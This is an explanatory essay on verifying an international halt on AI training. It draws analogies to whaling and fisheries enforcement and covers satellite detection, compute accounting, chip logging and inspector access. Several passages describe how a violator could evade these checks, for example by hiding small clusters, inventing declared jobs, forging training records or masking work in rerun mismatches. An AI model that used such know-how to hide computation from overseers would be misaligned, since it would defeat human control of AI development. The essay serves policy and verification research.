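Searches for data centres often start with documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using AI tools to find addresses in sources such as permits, then examining satellite images of the sites. Investigators can recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Unlike a ship, a building stays in place, so investigators who receive a tip can look back through years of images.

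Satellite imagery works well for finding very large sites. Epoch AI has mapped 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing, an average of about 157 megawatts (MW). But *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, published by 404 Media, reports Epoch AI's statement that many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power, based on visible cooling equipment, can also be wrong by a factor of two. Images can still expose false claims. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis where images contradicted company announcements.

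An image of a building's exterior doesn't show which chips are inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect that satellites usually won't be able to tell AI data centres from other data centres, and may have trouble telling data centres from factories. Infrared images give some evidence of use, because a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. SynMax, a company that sells such surveys, describes flying a thermal drone over a 50 MW unit at Vineland in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. The cooling equipment was installed but cold, so the unit wasn't yet running.

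Smaller sites are harder to find mainly because their cooling equipment is more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten traced this pattern across three cluster sizes. The last two columns of the table show how long each cluster would take to complete a forbidden run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
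| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of American commercial buildings | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Large cooling towers would be unusual there, since 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower but only 3% of smaller ones do. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have a cooling tower. Most of those presumably have modest rooftop units instead of tall arrays on the ground. An automated search would have to tell the two apart very reliably, or it would flag far more buildings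 than anyone could visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and may fail below that. The 10 MW threshold comes from one small study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

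The study also used sites that nobody was trying to hide, and a perfect score on a small test could be partly luck. A program that finds 30 sites out of 30, for example, could still plausibly miss one in ten of all such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public research suggests.

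A limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Nebraska site had about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, the capacity of a 10 MW site would rise from about 8,400 to 23,000 H100-equivalents. This would benefit someone who kept obtaining new chips after a halt began, but not someone who only hid older chips beforehand.

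Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one. A cluster too small for them to find reliably would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and other evidence might emerge in that time. But a violator could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year with 100 chips in a 12-metre container.

### Power records, aircraft and sensors on the ground

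Electricity records can expose a building that looks ordinary but uses far too much power. Most commercial buildings use less at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating the FLOP a site has performed from its energy use. It compares this to how economists have used electricity figures to question China's reported growth.

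A small forbidden run uses little energy in total. If each H100 draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the server, the 29,000 chip-days needed for 10²⁴ FLOP use roughly 0.7 gigawatt-hours, about as much as 65 American homes use in a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use a thousand times as much.

Even a 10 MW load has many innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it leaves out many in China and many that companies run for themselves. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. At 0.1 MW, the possible explanations include millions of American businesses.

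Power records are also hard to get. A foreign verifier needs the electricity company's cooperation, meters that the host government allows, or spies. Owners can also generate their own power, which is becoming normal for legitimate data centres. Power records are most useful in combination with images. The records may show that a building disguised as a warehouse uses too much electricity, and images may show too much cooling equipment at a building with a plausible electricity bill.

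Aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, which helps when the roof is ambiguous. But their photographs show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace. The Open Skies Treaty gave its members the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. A halt agreement could include a similar right, though it would be most likely to lapse when the parties stopped trusting each other.

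Most of these checks would miss underground sites. Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions and vibration from cooling equipment, but only from close by. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, which may be easier than detecting the finished site because builders have to remove earth and bring in equipment.

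Undersea data centres are a more speculative possibility. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal them. It describes their feasibility for training frontier models as unclear and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they are.

Intercepting internet traffic is less promising. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but the data stays on the network inside the building. Traffic to the outside world is modest and intermittent, and the owner can do without it.

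A small cluster might be hardest to find inside a large declared data centre, which already has the power supply and cooling. A thousand extra chips at a 100 MW site would raise its power use by only about 1%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking that data centres don't contain hidden rooms. This is probably easier than searching a country, if inspectors can see the building plans and walk through the whole site.

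### Informants, suppliers and intelligence agencies

When a site looks ordinary from outside, the best evidence may come from people who have been inside. Scher and colleagues list researchers, operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians among those who might know about a secret data centre. They expect some to come forward, because governments would probably adopt a halt only when many people were worried about AI. That seems reasonable for a large company, but a government setting up a secret project would try to choose people who didn't share those worries or were more afraid of its rivals.

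Payment could persuade some insiders to report undeclared capacity. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. The same formula would not work against a government that refuses to pay penalties, so the parties to a halt would have to fund the rewards in advance.

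Employees may also have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector doesn't by itself mark someone as an informant. Inspectors can interview only people they know about, so some proposals would also track where AI researchers work. Unexplained absences can reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

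Smaller projects have fewer potential informants. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same security measures and loyalties affect everyone. Human sources are still likely to be least reliable for the small sites that satellites also miss.

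Paperwork can sometimes expose small quantities of hardware. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site. C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the H100 price given earlier, that sum would buy about 430 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two months. Trade records show that chips moved, but investigators would still have to find the building where they ended up.

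Intelligence agencies can put such fragments together, and they have found secret sites in states that tried hard to hide them. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, more than two years before the plant began enriching. This is encouraging, but we don't know how often agencies succeed, because we can't count the secret sites that nobody has found.

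### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten think sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately concealing them, and they expect detection to become much harder below that size. They can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They have little public evidence on concealment, so the upper figure is a rough judgement.

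The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a plan for a joint American and Chinese agreement in July 2026, is more optimistic. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, mainly by finding the giant data centres and tracing other chips through customer records. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China started a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

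About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so that interval amounts to about 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The lower number could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half, and the higher number could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months. The group can tolerate this because its plan lets declared AI development continue under a rising ceiling. According to Alexander, it calculates that the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, but a halt that depends on nobody exceeding a fixed number of FLOP would have failed by then.

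Fishing vessels are easier to find than small data centres, partly because they stand out from their surroundings. A large metal object on open water is almost certainly a ship or a fixed structure, and a squid boat has to shine lights at night to attract its catch. A small data centre sits among thousands of other buildings and needs only the kinds of equipment that those around it also have.

Repeated searches also help more at sea than on land. The radar that Paolo and colleagues used detects over 70% of the 25-metre vessels it passes over. If misses were independent, three passes would detect at least 97% of these vessels. A data centre that looks like a warehouse in one image will look like one in later images too, so the verifier gains little from more images of the same kind and needs other evidence, such as a power reading or an informant's report.

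Inspectors eventually have to visit suspicious buildings, and the MIRI draft would allow no more than 20 challenge inspections per country each year. That may be enough for sites above 10 MW, if inspectors can use images and power records to rule out nearly all the innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. At 20 visits a year, checking 1,000 of them in one country would take 50 years, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on tips for sites below 10 MW.

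Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties can control the supply of new chips, the verifier would only have to search for chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips failed, and investigators could keep working through old images and sales records. But 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in just a month, so the search would probably have to succeed before the agreement took effect.

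## Checking what registered chips are doing

Even if every chip is registered and in its declared building, some could be training a banned model while the owner tells inspectors they are serving customers. The verifier therefore has to test the owner's account of what the chips are computing.

Fisheries authorities rely on a similar account. Skippers record what they caught, where and when, and officials use those records to enforce this year's limits and set next year's. A government committed one of the largest known catch-reporting frauds, in whaling.

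### The Soviet whaling returns

Members of the 1946 whaling convention had to report the species, sex, length and position of every whale they killed. The Soviet Union signed the convention and began falsifying its catch reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the true catches from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014). They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and that 178,726 of them, a third, were left out of the catch reports.

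| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

The table shows that the fleets reported more fin and sei whales than they killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham aren't sure why, but suggest that the number of reported whales may have had to match the amount of oil and meat. If so, the fleets were inventing legal catches to account for oil and meat from whales they had killed illegally. An AI developer could similarly invent permitted jobs to explain how busy its chips had been.

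The false data also led the regulator into a bad decision. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that males were being overhunted and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged everyone to hunt the females that the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

Soviet whaling ships carried Soviet inspectors throughout. In 1966 the inspectors on one fleet recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales it caught, or 73%, were taken in violation of the rules. The count was honest, but it went to the ministry that wanted the whales caught. Crews who met their production targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of salary. When inspectors tried to stop the killing of undersized whales in 1968, Moscow told them to work with the captains to meet the target.

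Other countries had plenty of clues. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union ran four Antarctic fleets, though two could easily have caught its 20% share of the permitted catch. Some governments may have attributed this to an inefficient planned economy. Scientists assessing the stocks found the Soviet catch rates so erratic that they ignored most of them. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed within a few years, and the shore stations that hunted them closed. But no government formally objected. The convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and some members feared that the Soviet Union would leave.

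Proof of the fraud came from Soviet insiders after the Cold War, years after the whaling had ended. Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* describes the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov's public disclosure as a national confession before 1,500 marine mammal scientists. According to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016), later researchers could correct most of the false figures largely because some Soviet biologists had kept secret records from the period.

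### What foreign observers changed

Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the scheme didn't start until 1972. The Soviet Union helped to delay it, at one point demanding that observers on its ships come only from communist countries. A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s explains the reluctance. According to the report, 60% of the Antarctic catch broke the rules, and the fleets would lose all of those whales if foreign inspectors came aboard.

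Ivashchenko and Clapham date the end of large-scale illegal catches to 1972. The observers were probably the main reason, since the Soviet fleets still took more than twice their Antarctic quota in the last season before the observers arrived. Whales were also scarcer by 1972, which might explain part of the change.

Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet whalers still illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. A catcher boat would radio ahead, and the factory ship's crew would distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the carcass. Japan and the Soviet Union supplied the observers for each other's ships, even though Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time. Some of the Japanese observers knew about the illegal catches and went along with them.

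American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres would have much less reason to overlook violations. But they would need records and instruments, because a person standing next to a rack of chips can't see which model it is running.

### Comparing reports with trade

Fisheries authorities can also check a vessel's catch reports against what reaches the market. Since 2000, the commission that manages Antarctic waters has required a catch document for every landing of toothfish. The document names the vessel and the fishing area, an official confirms the weight at landing, and the document stays with the fish through each export and import. Member countries are supposed to turn away toothfish that arrives without one. Investigators can add up the weights on the documents and compare the total with the catch that vessels reported.

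The comparison can work without such documents. In 2006 Shelley Clarke and colleagues used records from Hong Kong's shark-fin auctions to estimate that the trade took about 38 million sharks a year (range 26 to 73 million). By weight, that was three to four times the reported world catch. The same year, a review of Japanese market data led to the finding that Japan had been illegally taking or importing southern bluefin tuna for at least 20 years. Genetic tests on whale meat in Japanese and South Korean shops have repeatedly detected species that should not have been on sale.

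A trained model doesn't have to pass through a market, so the verifier can't count on finding it in one. But inference usually has customers. If an owner says it used half its chips all month to answer outside requests, inspectors could ask for the customers' names and compare the declared volume with their bills. This wouldn't work for models that a company or an army runs only for itself.

### Cameras and the accuracy of logbooks

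Trade records also miss anything a crew throws back into the sea, including dead dolphins and seabirds. An observer on deck can count those, but only on the trips the observer joins. Crews may also behave better on those trips, which fisheries researchers call the observer effect. Without an observer, logbooks can omit most of these deaths. Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers*, cite an Australian sardine fishery where skippers reported only 3.6% of the dolphin encirclements that observers recorded, and 1.9% of the deaths.

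In July 2015, Australia put cameras on vessels in a tuna and billfish fishery and in a fishery that catches sharks with gillnets. Analysts on shore aim to review footage of 10% of each vessel's hauls and compare it with the logbook. The fisheries regulator, AFMA, then tells skippers how accurate their reports were. Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from the first two years with cameras with those from the previous six years. They used only vessels that had fished in all eight years, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the gillnet fishery.

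| Entry in the logbook | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Seabirds, per 1,000 hooks | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Turtles, per 1,000 hooks | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Dolphins, per 1,000 metres of net | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Seals and sea lions, per 1,000 metres of net | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Discarded tuna and billfish, per 1,000 hooks | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Retained tuna and billfish, per 1,000 hooks | 19.3 | 19.7 |

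The study has no comparison group without cameras, so a change in the sea could explain some of the increase. But slow-breeding animals don't become six to twelve times as common in two years, and the retained catch hardly changed. Officials already checked the retained catch at landing, so skippers had little to gain from misreporting it.

The cameras alone probably weren't enough. A pilot project in Palau installed cameras without random audits or feedback, and logbooks from vessels with cameras didn't differ significantly from the others. In the Australian gillnet fishery, managers told skippers early on that they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards, and most reported discard rates there didn't rise. Skippers seem to have corrected the entries they expected someone to check.

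A camera that records every haul also avoids the main problem with occasional observers, because the crew can't tell which hauls an analyst will watch later. Several proposals for AI chips use a similar design, with continuous records that the verifier samples afterwards.

### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting starts with how much computation the registered chips could have performed. The verifier subtracts what the declared jobs needed and asks the owner to explain the rest. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days. It performs 10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the unexplained 10²⁴ is enough for a run at the limit in the MIRI draft.

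The 40% is an estimate, and a small error in it matters. If the owner had tuned the software to reach 50%, the site would have performed another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP missing from the accounts. The verifier should therefore work out how fast the declared jobs could have run rather than accept the owner's figure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that took longer than they should have and for chips that used more power than their jobs required.

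Real inefficiency would look much the same, and other governments had this difficulty with the oversized Soviet fleets. Inference makes the problem worse. A chip answering requests often spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units partly idle, so an honest owner may have a lot of unused capacity to explain.

The larger the site, the more precise the accounts have to be. A 1% error on 100,000 chips is about 10²⁴ FLOP a month. Baker and colleagues think that measurements from outside the chip suit rules under which a small undeclared fraction isn't a major concern. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP clearly isn't such a rule, but a limit of 10²⁷ might be, because even 10% of those 100,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it.

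### Re-running a sample of the declared jobs

Accounting also requires the declared jobs to be real. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check this that many later schemes build on. (Chinchilla was a language model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.) It works as follows:

- At random moments, the chip's built-in control software copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal the data.
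- The chip keeps the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
- The owner keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
- Inspectors later collect hashes from a sample of chips. For each one, the owner has to produce the training record that led to those weights.
- The verifier re-runs parts of the training to check that the record is genuine, and then adds up the FLOP.

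Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original work, so the verifier has to re-run only a sample. The month's work in the example above could be split into 100,000 pieces of 10²⁰ FLOP each. Re-running 300 of them would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of the total, which about 30 chips could finish in a month.

The same idea works for inference. The verifier records some of the requests and replies passing through a server, then reruns the requests on the declared model and compares the replies. This should be easier under a halt than under ordinary regulation, because most permitted work would use a fairly short list of existing models.

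Two runs of the same job don't match perfectly, though. Chips add numbers in slightly different orders, and the rounding errors can change a word of the output. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and an owner could hide other activity among them. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, existing prototypes leave about 1% of a server's output unexplained, and that would have to fall below 0.01% for this check to slow training substantially by itself. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting false training records designed to pass when the verifier re-runs only parts of them.

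### How many chips to inspect

If a share *q* of the chips would show a discrepancy, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find at least one bad chip with probability *P*, inspectors need

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *q*).

If a discrepancy affects 1% of chips, inspectors must check 299 random chips (*n* = 299) to have a 95% chance of finding it. The number is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million. This assumes that the owner can't predict which chips inspectors will choose, and that inspectors always recognise a bad one. If they noticed only half of the bad chips they examined, they would need to check about 600.

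The result is encouraging for a single site. One per cent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, which would take nine and a half months to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so monthly samples would have several chances to find them. Sampling is much less promising worldwide. If a month-long run used 1,000 of 20 million chips, or one in 20,000, a sample of 300 would have a 1.5% chance of including one of them.

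Shavit worked out the sampling problem in more detail. A chip provides evidence against its owner only if it saved a hash while taking part in the run. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, a chip that trains for a month has a 95% chance of saving at least one. Only hashes saved after the run passed the limit count as evidence, so Shavit's guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the limit. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the verifier would need to inspect about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a run on the scale of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

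The inspection workload depends heavily on the compute limit. Applying Shavit's formula to 20 million H100s gives roughly 1.5 million inspections a year for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 1,500 inspectors. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it gives 1,500 inspections a year, which two people could do. Shavit assumes that an illegal run uses its chips at full speed. A run at 40% of peak would need more chips and be easier to find, so the 10²⁴ limit would take only about 600 inspectors.

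That is a manageable number of people for an agreement of this importance. Ensuring that every chip keeps accurate records is harder. Shavit notes that many older chips lack the necessary security features, and that some chips do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, which nobody can yet reliably distinguish from training. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

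### Measuring from inside and outside the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. The first is security features inside the chip, as in Shavit's scheme. Two more use separate devices that either copy data passing between chips or measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Several layers together are much harder to defeat than one, if they don't share a weakness.

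Features inside the chip could give the most exact evidence, but they require everyone to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' hardware. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 alone in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A government that owned the chips would be far more likely to succeed in breaking their security, as with the keys for location checks. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

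Separate devices avoid some of this, because both sides can examine a simple device closely and engineers can attach it to chips already in use. A network tap, for example, copies a random sample of the data passing between servers. The sample can help distinguish training from inference, because training normally produces a heavy flow of corrections to the weights, while inference mostly moves text. However, taps that have access to all the traffic require changes to proprietary hardware next to the chips. Taps placed further away are easier to install but cover less of the traffic, and neither kind can read encrypted data without the key.

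A power meter reveals less about the owner's business and less about the job. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from inference by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise the training. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can learn how much power each kind of job normally uses on that site's chips. A verifier who wanted small margins of error might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

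Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, inspect its memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. In late 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Limiting the links between chips

The verifier could also make large training runs impractical without looking at the jobs. Training moves much more data between chips than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and the devices that limit the traffic, and wouldn't need to see any code.

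*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares the bandwidth of links between racks, now about 400 gigabytes per second, with what inference needs. Google's reported traffic implies that a rack doing inference needs only about 20 kilobytes per second of text. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would therefore leave enough room for inference, but sending one 10-gigabyte update to a model would take 28 hours, and a thousand updates would take more than three years.

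This looks decisive, but researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of generating answers, and that is inference. For these reasons the article concludes that a cap alone might hardly slow training. It proposes three stronger measures, any one of which it expects to make large training runs impractical with current methods:

- re-running enough inference, accurately enough, to leave less than 0.01% of the output unexplained
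- showing that permitted jobs account for more than 95% of the chips' work or memory
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes and reloading only the permitted model.

The article estimates that any of these would buy at least a year, unless AI systems were by then inventing new training methods quickly.

Small groups of chips are a more basic problem for a low limit. A group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without communicating with anything else. It would need more than 600 years for 10²⁷ FLOP. Restricting links is therefore a sensible way to enforce a high limit, but inspectors would have to combine it with other checks to enforce the low one in the MIRI draft.

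### Resident inspectors and chips that are switched off

Much of this technology isn't ready, so the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls. Those controls would later allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections. Resident inspectors could count chips, check seals and cables, read the meters, watch deliveries and choose which jobs to re-run.

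The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would work for the American government, so China would have little reason to rely on them, just as other whaling nations had little reason to rely on Soviet inspectors. They could still help prepare for foreign inspections, because companies would get used to resident officials and the officials could try out procedures that foreign inspectors might later use.

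Verifying that chips are doing nothing is much easier. A site with 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts when busy. If the owner switches the chips off and the site then draws only 50 kilowatts, at most about 50 chips could still be working, and they would need 19 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to check that the building had no other power source, and seals on the racks would show whether anyone had removed or restarted the chips.

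Nuclear inspectors did this kind of work at Yongbyon in North Korea, where they monitored the frozen reactor and reprocessing plant from 1994 until the government removed their seals and cameras and expelled them at the end of 2002. The monitoring made the restart obvious but couldn't prevent it. Switching chips off also makes them unusable, so governments would probably accept it only for part of the stock, or for a short time while inspectors set up better checks.

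### What is ready

The table combines estimates from Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the article on slowing training. The entry for switched-off chips is an inference from how simple the measurement is.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Now, if the host grants access | They can't see what a chip computes |
| Chips switched off | Now | Nobody can use the chips |
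| Slower links between racks | Within about a year | A small run fits inside one group |
| Re-running inference | Prototypes exist | About 1% of output remains unexplained |
| Accounting for work and memory | Probably practical, but no robust demonstration | Must cover more than 95% |
| Frequent memory erasure | May be impractical | Must erase more than 99.99% |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Up to two years to design and test | Engineers must then fit it to existing chips |
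| Reliable logs inside the chip | Limited versions exist | May require replacing insecure chips |

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that training can run efficiently across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods they reviewed need years of work, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They may be right about what is technically possible, but verification would then rely most on access in the early years, when the parties would trust each other least.

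### Access and secrecy

A Chinese inspector who can examine everything in an American data centre could also steal the model weights, as could an American inspector in a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Fishing has a milder version, since skippers don't want competitors to learn where they fish, but a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars or give an army an advantage.

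Hashes solve part of the problem. An owner can hand over a hash without revealing the data, and then can't substitute a different version. But the verifier eventually has to test the real data, and the two sides have to agree on where.

Baker and colleagues suggest a small trusted cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so the owner can't make them give false results. The owner controls the building around them, including the doors, cables and radio shielding, so that nothing leaves without its approval. The owner brings in the data, the computers run the agreed test, and ideally the only output is "pass" or "fail". That answer is a single bit, whereas a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 1.6 trillion bits. Harack and colleagues also make a shared data centre of this kind central to one of their schemes.

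Nobody had built such a cluster between rival governments when Baker and colleagues wrote, and they list it among the unsolved infrastructure problems. It could be small, since by the earlier calculation about 30 chips could re-run 300 pieces of a month's work from a site with 10,000 chips. It would be harder for each side to confirm that the other hadn't hidden anything in the hardware or the walls.

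The owner's chips could also run the test in a protected mode, known as confidential computing, that hides each party's data from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in safety tests with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. That pilot was cooperative and didn't show that the protection would withstand a government that owned the chips.

Shavit suggests that owners could remove the storage from a server and send the chips to a neutral site for physical inspection, so that no foreign inspector has to enter the data centre. Inspectors can check that links have been slowed or chips switched off without seeing code, weights or customers' data, which avoids much of the conflict. A country that distrusts inspectors might accept tighter limits on what its chips can do in return for less intrusive checks.

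Military sites will be the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting the chips doesn't expose anything else. Armed forces that refused could ask for an exemption, but even a small one would leave enough chips unmonitored to break a low limit on training runs. Exempting one chip in a thousand from a register of 20 million would leave 20,000 unmonitored, about twenty times as many as a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs.

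## Controlling supply and access, as port States do

Unmonitored chips are less dangerous if their owners can't add to them, so the parties to a halt could also control who gets new chips, at the few places every chip has to pass through. Countries use harbours this way to enforce fishing rules. A vessel can escape its flag State's control by changing flags, but it still has to land its catch, refuel and change crew, and the country with the harbour can refuse to let it. Inspecting a ship in harbour is also much cheaper and safer than chasing it across an ocean.

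### How a port check works

The Port State Measures Agreement, which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) brokered, took effect in June 2016. A foreign fishing vessel that wants to use a member country's port goes through five steps:

1. The captain asks in advance to enter one of the ports that the country has opened to foreign fishing vessels, and states the vessel's identity, its licences and the fish on board.
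2. Officials compare the request with licence records and lists of known offenders. They can also ask the flag State whether the catch was legal.
3. If they have sufficient proof of illegal fishing, they refuse entry or let the vessel in only to inspect it. A vessel in distress may always enter to get help.
4. Inspectors check the papers, gear and catch of some of the vessels that enter. If they find clear grounds to suspect illegal fishing, the vessel can't land its fish or refuel, though it still gets whatever the crew's safety requires.
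5. The country reports the results to the flag State and to other countries and organisations concerned.

The treaty had 86 parties in September 2026, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*. The European Union counts as one party, so the 86 represent 110 FAO members, including almost three-quarters of coastal states. China became the 82nd party in April 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *China joins major treaty to curb illegal fishing*.

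China has the world's ten busiest fishing ports, but its own vessels make over 99% of the visits to them. Worldwide, foreign vessels make less than 3% of port visits, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026). The agreement also asks countries to control their own fleets as effectively as they control foreign vessels, but Pew finds that they have largely neglected this. A halt that relied on each government to check its own companies' chips would probably have the same problem.

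### How much countries use it

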